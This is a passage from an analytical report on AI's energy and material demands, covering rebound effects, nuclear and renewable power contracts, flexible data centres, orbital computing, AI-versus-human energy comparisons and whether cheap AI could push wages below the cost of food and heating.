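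*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that companies will keep making this choice. It argues that even if hardware became ten times as efficient and software 1,000 times as efficient, the result would probably be deeper reasoning and larger deployments. This is plausible as long as better answers are worth paying for, but it assumes that demand will remain elastic over a combined 10,000-fold gain, which is far beyond the range of the estimates above.

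### Rebound outside the data centre

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that the debate about AI and the environment focuses too much on the direct use of electricity, water and materials. *Expert Assessment* (2025) uses their work to describe two kinds of rebound. Direct rebound occurs when people use an AI system more because it has become more efficient. Indirect rebound occurs when people spend the time or money AI saves them on other things that use energy. For example, a company might use AI to cut its delivery costs and lower its prices, and its customers might spend the savings on flights.

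Luccioni and colleagues recommend measuring AI's indirect effects and challenging the market pressures behind its growth. Measuring efficiency alone would miss the indirect effects, but their argument doesn't establish how large those effects are. *Expert Assessment* calls rebound one of the best-supported mechanisms of environmental harm from AI. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review, finds that work on AI's effects across the economy is limited and mostly conceptual, and that only 31% of those studies address rebound. The evidence for rebound from other technologies is much stronger than the evidence for its size in AI.

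Koomey and Masanet reject the Jevons explanation for AI's recent growth. They argue that demand is outpacing efficiency because a new technology is spreading quickly, which would happen even if efficiency did not improve. They also point out that rapid growth in electricity use from 2000 to 2005 prompted companies to improve efficiency. Growth in energy use can therefore lead to efficiency gains, the reverse of what Jevons described.

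AI use can grow both because prices fall and because people want the work AI does. Few people would use a coding agent, however useful, if it cost a thousand times as much. Past efficiency gains made such uses affordable, but this year's gain may have little effect on how quickly people adopt them. To separate the two causes, economists would need to know how much AI people would have used at the old price.

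### Whether demand will saturate

Efficiency would reduce electricity use much more if people eventually had as much AI as they wanted, as Jevons thought was roughly true of heat at home. In *AI Electricity use*, the economist John Quiggin (writing as John Q, 2026) expects something like this. He notes that OpenAI already has 900 million weekly users, so it can't gain many more, and that most people he knows use the free version of ChatGPT and are unlikely to pay. He also sees little sign that businesses gain enough from AI to justify a huge increase in spending.

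Quiggin estimates electricity use from OpenAI's accounts, using the $8 billion the company spent on serving customers in 2025. He assumes that a quarter of this went on electricity at 10 cents per kWh, which gives 20 TWh. Doubling this to cover other American companies gives about 1% of the country's electricity, a share he expects to reach 2% by 2030. If electricity were only a tenth of the cost, OpenAI's figure would be 8 TWh. But the calculation leaves out training, which he considers part of a race for scale that the market won't support.

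The number of users is a poor guide to future demand if each one can run many agents. A commenter on Quiggin's article made this objection, arguing that only the user's budget limits demand for agents. Quiggin replied that agents' mistakes build up when nobody checks each step, so businesses won't pay enough for them. Emberson and Sevilla estimate that demand for tokens is growing tenfold a year, which suggests that saturation has not started. But some of that growth comes from free or heavily discounted use, which brings in little or no revenue and which companies could end.

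Koomey and Masanet leave both possibilities open. They expect growth to depend on whether businesses earn a good return from AI and whether users trust its answers. If the amount of AI computing stopped growing, chips that became 40% more efficient each year would eventually cut its electricity use by about 29% a year. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to last about five years, and most of those now running are fairly new, so the fall would start slowly.

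## Engineering studies: clean power, flexible demand and computing in orbit

If AI computing keeps growing faster than its efficiency improves, companies will need more electricity, or will have to use the existing supply when and where other people need it less. Engineers have proposed new power stations, data centres that cut their use at peak times, and computers in orbit or underground. Cutting use at peak times could help soonest, but the cuts in published trials have mostly been much smaller than grids would need.

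### Clean power and new power

If a data centre buys the whole output of an existing 1 GW nuclear plant, the homes and factories that used to get that electricity need 1 GW from somewhere else, probably from gas plants. Emissions then rise as much as if the data centre had burned the gas itself, even though on paper it runs on clean electricity. Other customers also face the same shortage, which a new gas plant would have relieved while adding pollution. Clean power reduces competition only if it adds supply that would not otherwise exist, a condition energy analysts call additionality.

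Technology companies buy much of their clean electricity through power purchase agreements (PPAs), contracts to buy a plant's output at an agreed price, often for 10 to 20 years. A developer can use a PPA to get a construction loan, so the contract can lead to a plant that would not otherwise be built. But a PPA can also cover electricity from a plant that was already running or would have been built anyway. The total capacity under contract therefore overstates how much capacity the contracts have added.

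The companies' nuclear contracts differ in how much new supply they add, and some add none. In 2024 Google agreed to buy up to 500 MW from reactors that Kairos Power plans to build by 2035, and Microsoft agreed to buy the power from an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island that had closed in 2019. Both deals would add supply, though years after the data centres now under construction open. Amazon instead contracted for power from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, which was already supplying the PJM grid. Federal regulators rejected a plan to expand the direct connection between the plant and Amazon's site, and in 2025 Amazon agreed to take 1,920 MW through the grid, which is still power that other customers had been using.

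Meta's contract for the Clinton plant in Illinois is harder to classify. The plant's state subsidy ends in 2027, and its owner might have closed it without a new buyer for its power. The contract preserves 1.1 GW of supply if the plant would otherwise have closed, but adds only a planned 30 MW upgrade if it would have stayed open.

Wind and solar contracts more often pay for new plants, but like Ireland's 80% rule, they often match a data centre's electricity use only over a whole year. In 2024 Qingyu Xu and colleagues at Princeton modelled yearly matching and found that it hardly reduced long-run emissions, because the contracts mostly replaced wind and solar farms that developers would have built anyway. Matching consumption hour by hour reduced emissions further but cost more.

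Researchers at Harvard ignored contracts and looked at the power plants in each data centre's region. Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* reports that about 54% of the electricity for 403 very large American sites came from fossil fuels in the year to April 2025. This method describes the grids that the sites depend on, but it gives a company no credit for a wind farm it paid for, so it can't show what the contracts added. At the COP31 climate talks in November 2026, negotiators launched a voluntary pledge to power AI with cleaner energy, but CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity* reports that the American companies leading the build-out had not signed it.

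### Gas and solar plants for data centres

Many developers who can't get a grid connection quickly are turning to gas. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas plants to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Satellite images show developers have started clearing land or building at about a fifth of the American projects. If the forecast refers to installed capacity, which has to exceed demand by 30% to 70%, the plants would serve about 9 to 21 GW of demand.

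A data centre with its own gas plant leaves grid power for other customers but competes with them for turbines and fuel. In the model of American data centres that HEC Paris describes, a 20% rise in gas costs cuts output in the rest of the economy by about 0.15% of GDP, roughly twice the loss from the data centres' demand alone. Renewables would avoid that risk, but the study's cost estimates for new supply range from $300 billion with gas to $800 billion with renewables and storage.

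A solar plant needs much more land than a gas plant. Mark Bolinger and Greta Bolinger at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American solar farms whose panels follow the Sun typically produce 394 MWh per acre each year, an average of 11 watts per square metre over day and night. A data centre drawing a constant 1 GW would need about 90 square kilometres at that density. If 60% of the electricity goes through batteries that lose 15% of it, the area rises to about 100 square kilometres. That is 25 times the 4 square kilometres assumed earlier for the campus.

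That land would hold about 6 GW of panels. The think tank Ember calculated in 2025 that 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries could meet 97% of a constant 1 GW demand in Las Vegas. A cloudier place would need more of both, or a backup plant for overcast weeks in winter.

The panels would weigh around 300,000 tonnes at 11 kilograms per square metre, most of it glass. The solar farm would need about 17,000 tonnes of copper at 2.8 tonnes per megawatt, a little over half as much as the data centre. The batteries would contain about 1,700 tonnes of lithium at 0.1 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, well under 1% of annual world production.

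One such plant would hardly affect anyone else's supply of these materials, but 100 GW would require solar farms covering about 10,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Lebanon, and batteries using more than half of a year's production of lithium, which car makers also want. Companies can put solar farms in deserts where few people want the land, but data centres are harder to put there because they need workers and fibre-optic cables.

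Companies that build whatever is cheapest are unlikely to choose only solar. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) models the power plants that the United States would add for large new customers such as data centres. For 25 GW of new demand, the cheapest additions include 11.3 GW of solar and 7.5 GW of gas. Beyond 50 GW, the cheapest additions are mostly gas.

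### Cutting use at peak times

Grids need enough power stations and lines for the few hours of highest demand, so much of this equipment is idle for the rest of the year. Suppose a grid can supply 100 GW, and demand passes 95 GW in 20 hours a year. A new 5 GW data centre would cause shortages in those hours if it ran constantly, but if it switched off for them, the grid could supply it for the other 8,740 hours without any new power stations.

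The Cornell researchers who studied American grid costs estimate that data centres could reduce the need for expensive upgrades by using less electricity for 22 hours a year, Kantra reports. A company with sites in several regions could move some of its computing to another region during those hours.

Johnson and colleagues, two of whom work at EPRI, tested how much new demand the existing American power stations could serve in this way. Their model matches supply and demand hour by hour in 16 regions, allows no new plants, and puts the new demand wherever it needs the fewest cuts. The table gives national averages, weighted by each region's share of the new demand:

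| New demand (GW) | Share of its yearly energy cut | Hours with cuts | Deepest cut | Longest cut (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | under 0.1% | 2 | 53% | 2 |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 16 | 79% | 5 |
| 75 | 0.2% | 62 | 88% | 8 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 146 | 97% | 13 |
| 150 | 1.5% | 459 | 98% | 26 |

Stating the cuts as a yearly share makes them look easier than they are. A cut of 0.25% could mean switching off completely for 22 hours or reducing power by an eighth for 175 hours, which require very different equipment. With 50 GW of new demand, 14 of the 16 regions need a cut of more than 90% in at least one hour. During such an hour, a data centre there would have to shut down almost entirely or supply nearly all its own power.

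Trials have mostly shown shallower cuts. Johnson and colleagues cite an AI data centre that reduced its power by 25% for three hours. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia-backed trial shows AI data centers can flexibly adjust power use* reports that an operator cut power use to about 66% in less than a minute, in a British trial run by National Grid, Nvidia, EPRI and the software company Emerald AI. It also reports that one data centre could run at 10% of capacity for 10 hours, but even that 90% cut falls short of what 14 of the 16 regions would need in their worst hour. The article relies on a Bloomberg report, and Johnson and colleagues, who wrote later, use only the 25% result for comparison.

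Operators have a strong reason to accept the cuts. They would lose less than 0.1% of a year's electricity, and Energy Connects' *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says* reports that flexible data centres could connect up to five years sooner in some cases. But an operator that keeps running through the peak needs batteries or generators, so the extra capacity may still be needed, only at its own site instead of on the grid. Covering an eight-hour cut, the longest in any region with 50 GW of new demand, would take about 8 GWh of batteries for each gigawatt replaced.

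Developers also aren't choosing the places where data centres would need to cut their power use least. EPRI expects data centres to add 49 GW of peak demand between 2024 and 2030, about 13 GW of it in the South Atlantic, which includes Virginia. The best arrangement in the model puts less than 4 GW there. If data centres are built where announced and no power plants are added, those in the South Atlantic would have to cut their use in more than 550 hours a year. Industry groups claim that flexibility could make room for about 100 GW nationally. Johnson and colleagues consider roughly half of that practical, and even their figures are upper limits because the model leaves out some constraints within each grid.

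Flexible data centres ease the shortage of peak capacity, but they still compete for fuel because they use nearly as much energy as inflexible ones. If companies cannot build new plants, existing plants have to run more. The energy part of the wholesale price is then 4% higher with 75 GW of new demand, and 28% higher with 150 GW, than if companies could build.

Flexibility is still useful when companies build new capacity. Latitude Media's *The long-term grid impacts of data center flexibility* describes a study in which data centres stop drawing power from the grid during the most expensive 1% to 2% of hours. This cuts new gas plant construction by up to 15%, or roughly 12 GW, which would free turbines for other buyers.

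Moving work away from busy hours throughout the year could also lower costs, but it demands more of operators. MIT's *How data centers can better manage energy use* reports cuts in power system costs of up to 5% in Texas, 4% in the Mid-Atlantic and 2% in the West. Data centres would have to move more than 20% of their consumption, and sometimes about half. The underlying study, *Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions* (Senga, Wang and Knittel, 2026), finds that emissions may rise where renewables are scarce, because steadier demand favours plants that run around the clock.

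### Computing in orbit

A data centre in space would need no farmland, river water or grid connection. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's plan for one, Project Suncatcher. Satellites carrying Google's AI chips would fly in groups, for example 81 within a radius of 1 km, and exchange data by laser. They would follow the line between day and night, in almost constant sunlight. A solar panel there can collect up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at a middle latitude on Earth.

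The study estimates that a recent Starlink communications satellite gets about 28 kW from 105 square metres of panels. At that rate, 1 GW would take 3.7 square kilometres of panels and about 36,000 satellites. At 575 kg each, they would weigh 20,500 tonnes and fill about 100 of SpaceX's planned Starship rockets, assuming each rocket carries 200 tonnes. The satellites would last about five years.

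Launch costs determine whether this is affordable. At $3,600 per kilogram, the study's figure for the current price, launching the satellites costs $14,700 per kilowatt for each year of their lifetime. Power for an American data centre costs $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year. If the launch price fell to $200 per kilogram, the yearly cost would drop to $810, which is within that range. But that figure excludes the cost of making the satellites, and Starlink satellites don't carry racks of AI chips or the radiators those chips need.

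Google's researchers think launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035. SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. At that rate, going from $1,800 to $200 would take almost ten more doublings, or about 370,000 tonnes, which means around 180 Starship launches a year for ten years. If all those launches carried AI satellites like the Starlink ones, they could add 1.75 GW a year. If each satellite lasted five years, the total in orbit would level off at about 9 GW, compared with the 120 GW of data centres on Earth today. Orbital computing could relieve only a small part of the competition for power by 2035, unless satellites become much lighter or rockets fly far more often.

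Heat is a further difficulty. Space is cold, but a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can lose it only as infrared radiation. A flat radiator with two exposed sides gives off:

power = 2 × emissivity × σ × area × temperature⁴

Emissivity measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴. At 300 K (27 °C) and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre of radiator gives off 827 watts, so 1 GW needs 1.2 square kilometres. If one side faced the Sun and absorbed a tenth of the light, the area would rise to about 1.45 square kilometres. Running the radiator at 350 K would cut the 1.2 square kilometres to 0.65, but the chips would have to stay hotter. These areas are all possible for a system with 3.7 square kilometres of solar panels, but the radiators add mass that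 rockets have to lift. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave testing a cooling system to later work.

Other engineers are trying to reduce the mass. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes combining the solar panel, computer and radiator in one structure. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes hanging computers and panels along tethers, each providing 2 to 20 MW, so 1 GW would take at least 50 tethers.

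Tests of computing in orbit have been tiny so far. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) notes that satellites already use AI for jobs such as detecting clouds in their images. The start-up Starcloud put a single Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025. SpaceX applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, but the application doesn't show that the design works. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) puts general-purpose orbital data centres last of three stages, after AI that processes a satellite's own data and AI services for users such as ships and aircraft.

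Google has tested its chips for radiation on the ground, using a proton beam. The high-bandwidth memory was the part most sensitive to the total dose, but it showed no irregularities until it had received more than twice the dose expected over five years in orbit. Technicians can't replace a failed chip in orbit, so the simplest solution is to launch spares. An orbital data centre would then need more chips and memory than one on Earth for the same work, and phone and computer makers are now short of both.

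### Computing underground

In *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory*, Jared Reser suggests that AI could run deep underground. Some data centres already occupy old bunkers and mines. According to TeckNexus' *Underground AI Data Centers*, companies choose these sites for physical security and stable temperatures.

Rock can keep a small underground data centre cool but can't absorb the heat of a large one for long. A spherical cavern 200 metres across, with walls 30 °C warmer than the distant rock, would lose only about 0.1 MW through typical granite once temperatures settled. A 1 GW data centre produces 10,000 times as much heat, so its operator would have to use air or water to carry nearly all of it to the surface. The electricity would normally come from the surface too. Building underground therefore saves land, which data centres need less than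 any other resource.

### How long any supply can last

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, argue that steady growth in energy use would exhaust any source surprisingly soon. If demand grows continuously at a rate r, it reaches a fixed yearly supply after:

time = ln(supply ÷ present demand) ÷ r

The logarithm makes the size of the supply matter much less than the growth rate. Nachtrieb and Smith put the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year and the sunlight reaching Earth at about 8,600 times that. These are the times their formula gives for several supplies:

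| Yearly supply | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Twice present energy use | 23 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times present use | 230 | 46 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 302 | 60 |
| The Sun's whole output | 1,020 | 204 |

Nachtrieb and Smith treat space as the natural place to expand once growth exceeds what Earth's resources can support. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would profit if they were right, but anyone can check the formula.

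The assumption that growth continues at the same rate is doubtful. The 15% is the recent yearly growth of all data centres, though Nachtrieb and Smith label it as AI growth. The 60-year result applies that rate immediately to all the energy the world uses. If only data centres grew at 15%, starting from 485 TWh, they would take about 100 years to need all the sunlight reaching Earth. In the final year, companies would have to add collectors for about 14% of that sunlight. Growth would have to slow long before then, because nobody could build so much so quickly or find the land for it.

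Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI's growth, including higher electricity prices, better efficiency and a shortage of new text for training. None of these affects their results, because the model's growth rates are fixed inputs. Real growth rates respond to prices and to what people want. American electricity demand hardly grew for two decades before the data-centre boom, even though the country could have generated more.

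## Comparative studies: AI without physical bodies

An AI that exists only as software needs no food, housing or transport. Farming covers nearly half of the world's habitable land, or about 48 million square kilometres, while all of today's data centres might cover 480 square kilometres. If AI systems stay virtual and want mostly virtual things, they could leave most of the physical world to people. This would also require each system to use few resources and the number of systems to stay limited.

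*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a world in which computer emulations of human brains, or "ems", do most of the work. Most ems work in virtual offices and enjoy virtual luxuries that cost very little. Hanson still expects their total demand to be large, because anyone with the hardware can copy an em, and ems multiply until they earn little more than the cost of running them. They crowd into a few dense cities that need enormous amounts of power and cooling. Humans live elsewhere and get most of their income from investments.

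In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom also argue that digital minds could need fewer resources than people and multiply much faster. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) discusses Shulman and Bostrom's idea of "super-beneficiaries", digital beings that get more well-being than humans from the same resources. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would give such beings most of the resources, so the low needs of AI systems would be a reason to give them more. Fernandez and colleagues expect competition over resources if people come to believe, even wrongly, that AI systems are conscious. AI systems without bodies could then gain resources through human laws.

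A digital mind might use a lot of electricity on today's hardware. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. If one chip could match a brain, as Carlsmith's estimate suggests, a digital mind would use about 2.5 times as much electricity as an average American uses at home. On chips 200 times as efficient, it would need about 6 watts, but 100 billion copies would still draw 640 GW, more than five times the capacity of all today's data centres.

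### AI and people on the same task

*The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) compares the emissions of AI systems and people doing the same work. It assumes that a person writes 300 words an hour, so a 250-word page takes 50 minutes. It then counts 50 minutes' share of the person's annual emissions, including those from travel and heating, which comes to 1,400 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for an American and 180 grams for an Indian.

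For ChatGPT, they counted 0.4 grams for answering a request and 1.8 grams for the request's share of training, assuming monthly retraining and 10 million requests a day. They concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person per page, and 310 to 2,900 times less per image. They estimated that an illustrator takes 3.2 hours to make an image by dividing a typical fee by a typical hourly rate.

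The published ratios look too high for these inputs. Tomlinson and colleagues report a ratio of 1,100 for ChatGPT against an American, but 1,400 grams divided by 2.2 is about 640. The published ratios also leave out the user's time, although Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that an American who spends a minute writing the request accounts for about 30 grams. Including that minute reduces the ratio from 640 to about 44. If the user spends another ten minutes checking and correcting the page, it falls to about 4.5.

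Most of the same team then worked with Shaolei Ren on a more cautious comparison. Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, counted only the electricity people use at home, and assumed 500 words per page:

| Who or what writes the page | Electricity (kWh) |
|---|---|
| American | 0.85 |
| Indian | 0.066 |
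| Llama-3-70B, a medium-sized model | 0.020 |
| Gemma-2B, a very small model | 0.00024 |

The American writer uses 44 times as much energy as the medium-sized model, and the Indian writer uses 3.4 times as much. Both write at the same speed, so the difference comes from how they live. Ren and colleagues warn that larger models could use more energy than human workers, especially in India.

The AI figures in this comparison have since moved in both directions. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) cites evidence that tests outside commercial services overstate the energy of answering requests by a factor of 4 to 20, but agents use more energy. *TokWatt*'s estimate of 150 Wh for a coding agent's task equals 18 minutes of an average American's home electricity use, or nearly four hours of an average Indian's. By this method, an agent that saves a programmer an hour would use less electricity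 than the average American uses at home in that hour, but more than the average Indian does.

*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* estimates that extracting its own data with Microsoft's Copilot emitted about 39 kg of carbon dioxide. By Tomlinson and colleagues' method, an American accounts for that much in 23 hours, so the AI would have emitted less than a person doing the same work if it saved more than about three working days.

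Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar argument at a summit in India in February 2026. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human". According to The American Bazaar, Altman thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model and a person each need to answer a question, and that AI had probably caught up by that measure. Critics online called this "dystopian".

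His claim about single questions is plausible even if we count only the brain's energy. Google's 0.24 Wh for a typical Gemini prompt would run a 20-watt brain for 43 seconds, and many questions take a person longer than that. The comparison with raising a child is less useful. At 2.5 kWh of food a day, a person eats about 18 MWh in 20 years, so training Grok 4 took as much energy as about 17,000 people get from food in that time. One model can answer far more questions than 17,000 people, but parents don't raise children to answer questions, and using AI doesn't recover the energy spent raising them.

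### Whether the person's energy is saved

A writer still needs heating and food when AI writes the page. By Ren and colleagues' figures, the writer's home uses 0.85 kWh either way during the 100 minutes the page would have taken to write by hand. The AI adds 0.02 kWh, raising the total to 0.87 kWh.

A 75-watt laptop uses 0.125 kWh in 100 minutes, six times as much as the AI, so switching off the writer's laptop for that time would save about 0.1 kWh overall. If the writer uses the time to produce another page, no energy is saved, but more gets written. A 30-kilometre drive in a petrol car takes about 19 kWh of fuel, which would cancel the laptop savings from about 180 pages.

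Ren and colleagues argue that environmental accounts should include an employee's whole footprint, because the employer rents part of the person's life but pays a salary that supports all of it. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility for past emissions, but it doesn't show how much emissions would fall if the employer stopped paying. The employee would probably find another job, claim benefits or live on savings, and would still use energy in each case.

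Energy use could fall further if a company closed an office or its former staff stopped commuting. People who lose income might also buy less, but that saving would come from their being poorer. The full saving in the comparisons would require fewer people to exist, which neither study proposes. Ren and colleagues consider it improbable that AI will simply replace people, and both studies warn that cheap AI could lead to much more content.

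The task comparisons therefore provide little evidence about how much energy is left for people. They better support the claim that AI can do some kinds of work with less energy than a worker needs to live, which matters for wages.

### What a body would add

Manufacturers' specifications give a sense of how much weight and power a robot's body adds to its computing:

| Machine | Weight | Power |
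|---|---|---|
| Figure 03, a humanoid robot | about 60 kg | about 0.46 kW while working |
| Fanuc R-2000iC/210F, a large industrial arm | 1,090 kg | about 2.5 kW on average |
| Nvidia DGX B200, a server with eight AI chips | 142 kg | up to 14.3 kW |
| One chip's share of that server | 18 kg | up to 1.8 kW |

The humanoid's average power of 0.46 kW is its 2.3 kWh battery capacity divided by its running time of about five hours. This is much less than one chip's share of the server's power, and it includes the humanoid's onboard computer. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer made for robots, draws up to 130 watts, so a humanoid with one would use most of its power for moving and sensing. If a data centre controlled the robots instead and one B200 could run ten of them, each robot would need up to 180 watts of server power and less than 2 kg of server hardware. Its body would then account for most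 of the energy and almost all of the weight.

A humanoid robot working 16 hours a day would use about 7.4 kWh daily, three times the energy in a person's food. A hundred million of them would use about 270 TWh a year before charging losses, more than half of what all data centres used in 2025. They could also strain the supply of rare earths. If each needed 3 kg of rare-earth magnets, a rough assumption, together they would need 300,000 tonnes of magnets, more than the world now makes in a year.

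Keeping AI virtual would avoid the demand that physical bodies create, but AI would still need computing hardware. Estimates of that hardware's footprint vary widely. Tomlinson and colleagues found that making and recycling the chips and servers added almost nothing to the emissions of a request. Ren and colleagues made the deliberately cautious choice to double the carbon and water footprint of running the model to account for manufacturing.

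### How software causes physical demand

Software without a physical body can still cause materials to be used, because people and companies carry out its orders. Making a tonne of steel takes about 5,800 kWh of energy. If an AI agent used 150 Wh to design a warehouse and order one tonne of steel for it, making the steel would take about 39,000 times as much energy as the agent used. The steel belongs in the agent's footprint if the agent made the warehouse profitable enough to build, but the agent has added almost nothing if a human manager would have ordered the same steel anyway.

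The same happens across an economy when AI makes people more productive. They earn more and spend some of the extra income on larger homes, flights and goods. The IEA estimates that AI-driven growth could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4% compared with no such growth. At the world's present use of about 633 exajoules (EJ) a year, that is 6 to 25 EJ. The agency expects data centres to use 950 TWh, or 3.4 EJ, in 2030. AI without bodies could therefore cause more energy use through economic growth than through its own computers.

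The IEA worked with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to model how much AI could raise productivity task by task. The range depends on how widely businesses adopt AI. The estimate assumes that the extra growth comes mostly from knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, where extra output needs relatively little energy. For example, a law firm that handles more cases needs much less extra electricity than a steelworks that produces more steel. If AI brought a boom in construction or robot-making, the estimate would probably be too low. The IEA also finds that energy policy and technology affect energy demand much more than AI-driven growth does.

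AI can also save energy in the physical economy, for example by adjusting industrial processes. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 EJ by 2035, equivalent to 3% of global final energy consumption. These potential savings depend on companies overcoming barriers to wider use, such as a shortage of digital skills, fragmented data and equipment without digital connections. Rebound could also reduce them. If companies achieved half the savings and rebound cancelled 30% of those, about 4.6 EJ would remain, less than the low end of the growth effect.

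Subtracting one IEA estimate from the other wouldn't give a reliable net effect. Wider adoption would raise both the growth and the savings, and the two estimates depend on different kinds of adoption. For example, a bank can use AI to serve more customers without any factory using it to save gas.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic result for emissions. Its economic model includes savings from using AI, but emissions from the rapid build-up of computing equipment outweigh them unless governments adopt stricter climate policies. The model assumes a carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020, rising 2.5% a year to only about $43 in 2100. It has no separate energy sector, and represents AI's energy use by giving AI equipment a higher carbon intensity. The result is a warning about growth under weak climate policy, and doesn't measure how much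 energy people would have to give up.

Even large worldwide savings may not help the people who compete with a data centre. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that the environmental benefits of a useful application in one sector shouldn't be credited to all AI infrastructure, and that claims of savings need to state what would have happened without the AI. A cement works that uses AI to burn less gas leaves more gas for other buyers, but this doesn't help a housing estate waiting for grid capacity that a data centre has reserved.

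## Economic models of people and AI bidding for the same resources

If AI can do a job with less energy than the worker needs to live, competition could push the worker's pay below the cost of food and heating. Economists disagree about whether this would happen, mainly because they assume different resources will be scarce. Some think it will be computing hardware, which only AI needs, while others think it will be land and energy, which people need too.

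### Paid work when AI is better at everything

The hopeful case relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each gives up something different to do a task. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024), applies this principle to a future in which AI outperforms people at every job. In Smith's example, one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of engineering in an hour, while a human doctor produces $200 worth of care. If there isn't enough computing power for both jobs, using it for medicine produces $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient.

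This works only if AI has a limit that people don't share, such as computing power. Energy is not such a limit, because people need it too. Smith expects computing power to stay scarce, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. Today's market supports his view, because electricity is only about a tenth of the cost of running an H100, and shortages of memory and silicon limit how many servers companies can install.

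Smith also claims that no amount of AI could make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for AI. Comparative advantage would still give people work, but it would not guarantee good pay. If compute became so plentiful that an extra unit produced only $100 worth of engineering, companies would also use compute for medicine until an extra unit earned only $100 there. The human doctor does a fifth as much in an hour as the AI, so she could charge only $20 an hour.

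Poleg makes a similar argument about energy. He even expects people to take back jobs that software does now, such as sorting email, so that the energy can go to missile defence or vaccine development. But energy prices high enough to stop people using AI for email would also make food and heating expensive.

Ren and colleagues estimate that a medium-sized model uses 0.02 kWh to write a page that takes a person 100 minutes. If energy were AI's only cost and the pages were equally good, nobody would pay a person more per page than the price of 0.02 kWh. A person who wrote six pages in a ten-hour day would earn enough to buy 0.12 kWh, while a person's daily food contains about 2.5 kWh. A higher energy price wouldn't help, because it would raise both the pay and the cost of food. If electricity were a tenth of AI's cost, the day's pay would buy 1.2 kWh, still less than half of the energy in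 the food. Scarce energy could therefore leave people with plenty of work but too little pay to feed themselves.

### When a wage no longer buys enough energy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any work people can. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) objects that comparative advantage shows only that both sides gain from trade. The principle does not guarantee that wages stay above any particular level, so a person could have a job and still be unable to buy food.

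The energy price at which this happens depends on the wage and on how much energy the person needs:

threshold price = daily wage ÷ energy needed per day

Suppose a person earns $100 a day and needs goods each day that take 50 kWh to make and run. This is realistic, since world energy use averages about 60 kWh per person per day. At $0.10 per kWh, the energy costs $5. The price would have to rise 20-fold, to $2 per kWh, before energy used up the whole wage.

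The person would run short of money well before that, because wages also have to cover other expenses. If those come to $60 a day, the threshold is $0.80. For someone who earns $5 a day and needs 10 kWh, the threshold is $0.50 even with no other expenses. A falling wage also lowers the threshold, though probably not by much this decade. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. That would lower the threshold for a $100 wage from $2 to $1.77.

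AI companies could afford much higher electricity prices more easily than households could. If the price of electricity rose twentyfold, buying an H100 GPU and powering it for five years would cost only 2.7 times as much.

New supply would normally arrive long before the price reached $2 per kWh. In the study that HEC Paris summarised, renewables and storage for data centres cost about $7 billion per gigawatt. A plant supplying a constant gigawatt would earn about $0.9 billion a year at $0.10 per kWh and recover its cost in eight years. At $2, it would earn $17.5 billion a year and recover its cost in five months. Investors would rush to build more plants, and the added supply would lower the price.

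A price of $2 could last only if something stopped people from building new power supply, even at very high prices. Governments could refuse permits, or manufacturers could be unable to make enough turbines, transformers and panels. AI's demand would also have to keep growing faster than supply. Such obstacles can delay new supply for years, as the waits for turbines and grid connections show, but they would have to persist even though builders could make enormous profits.

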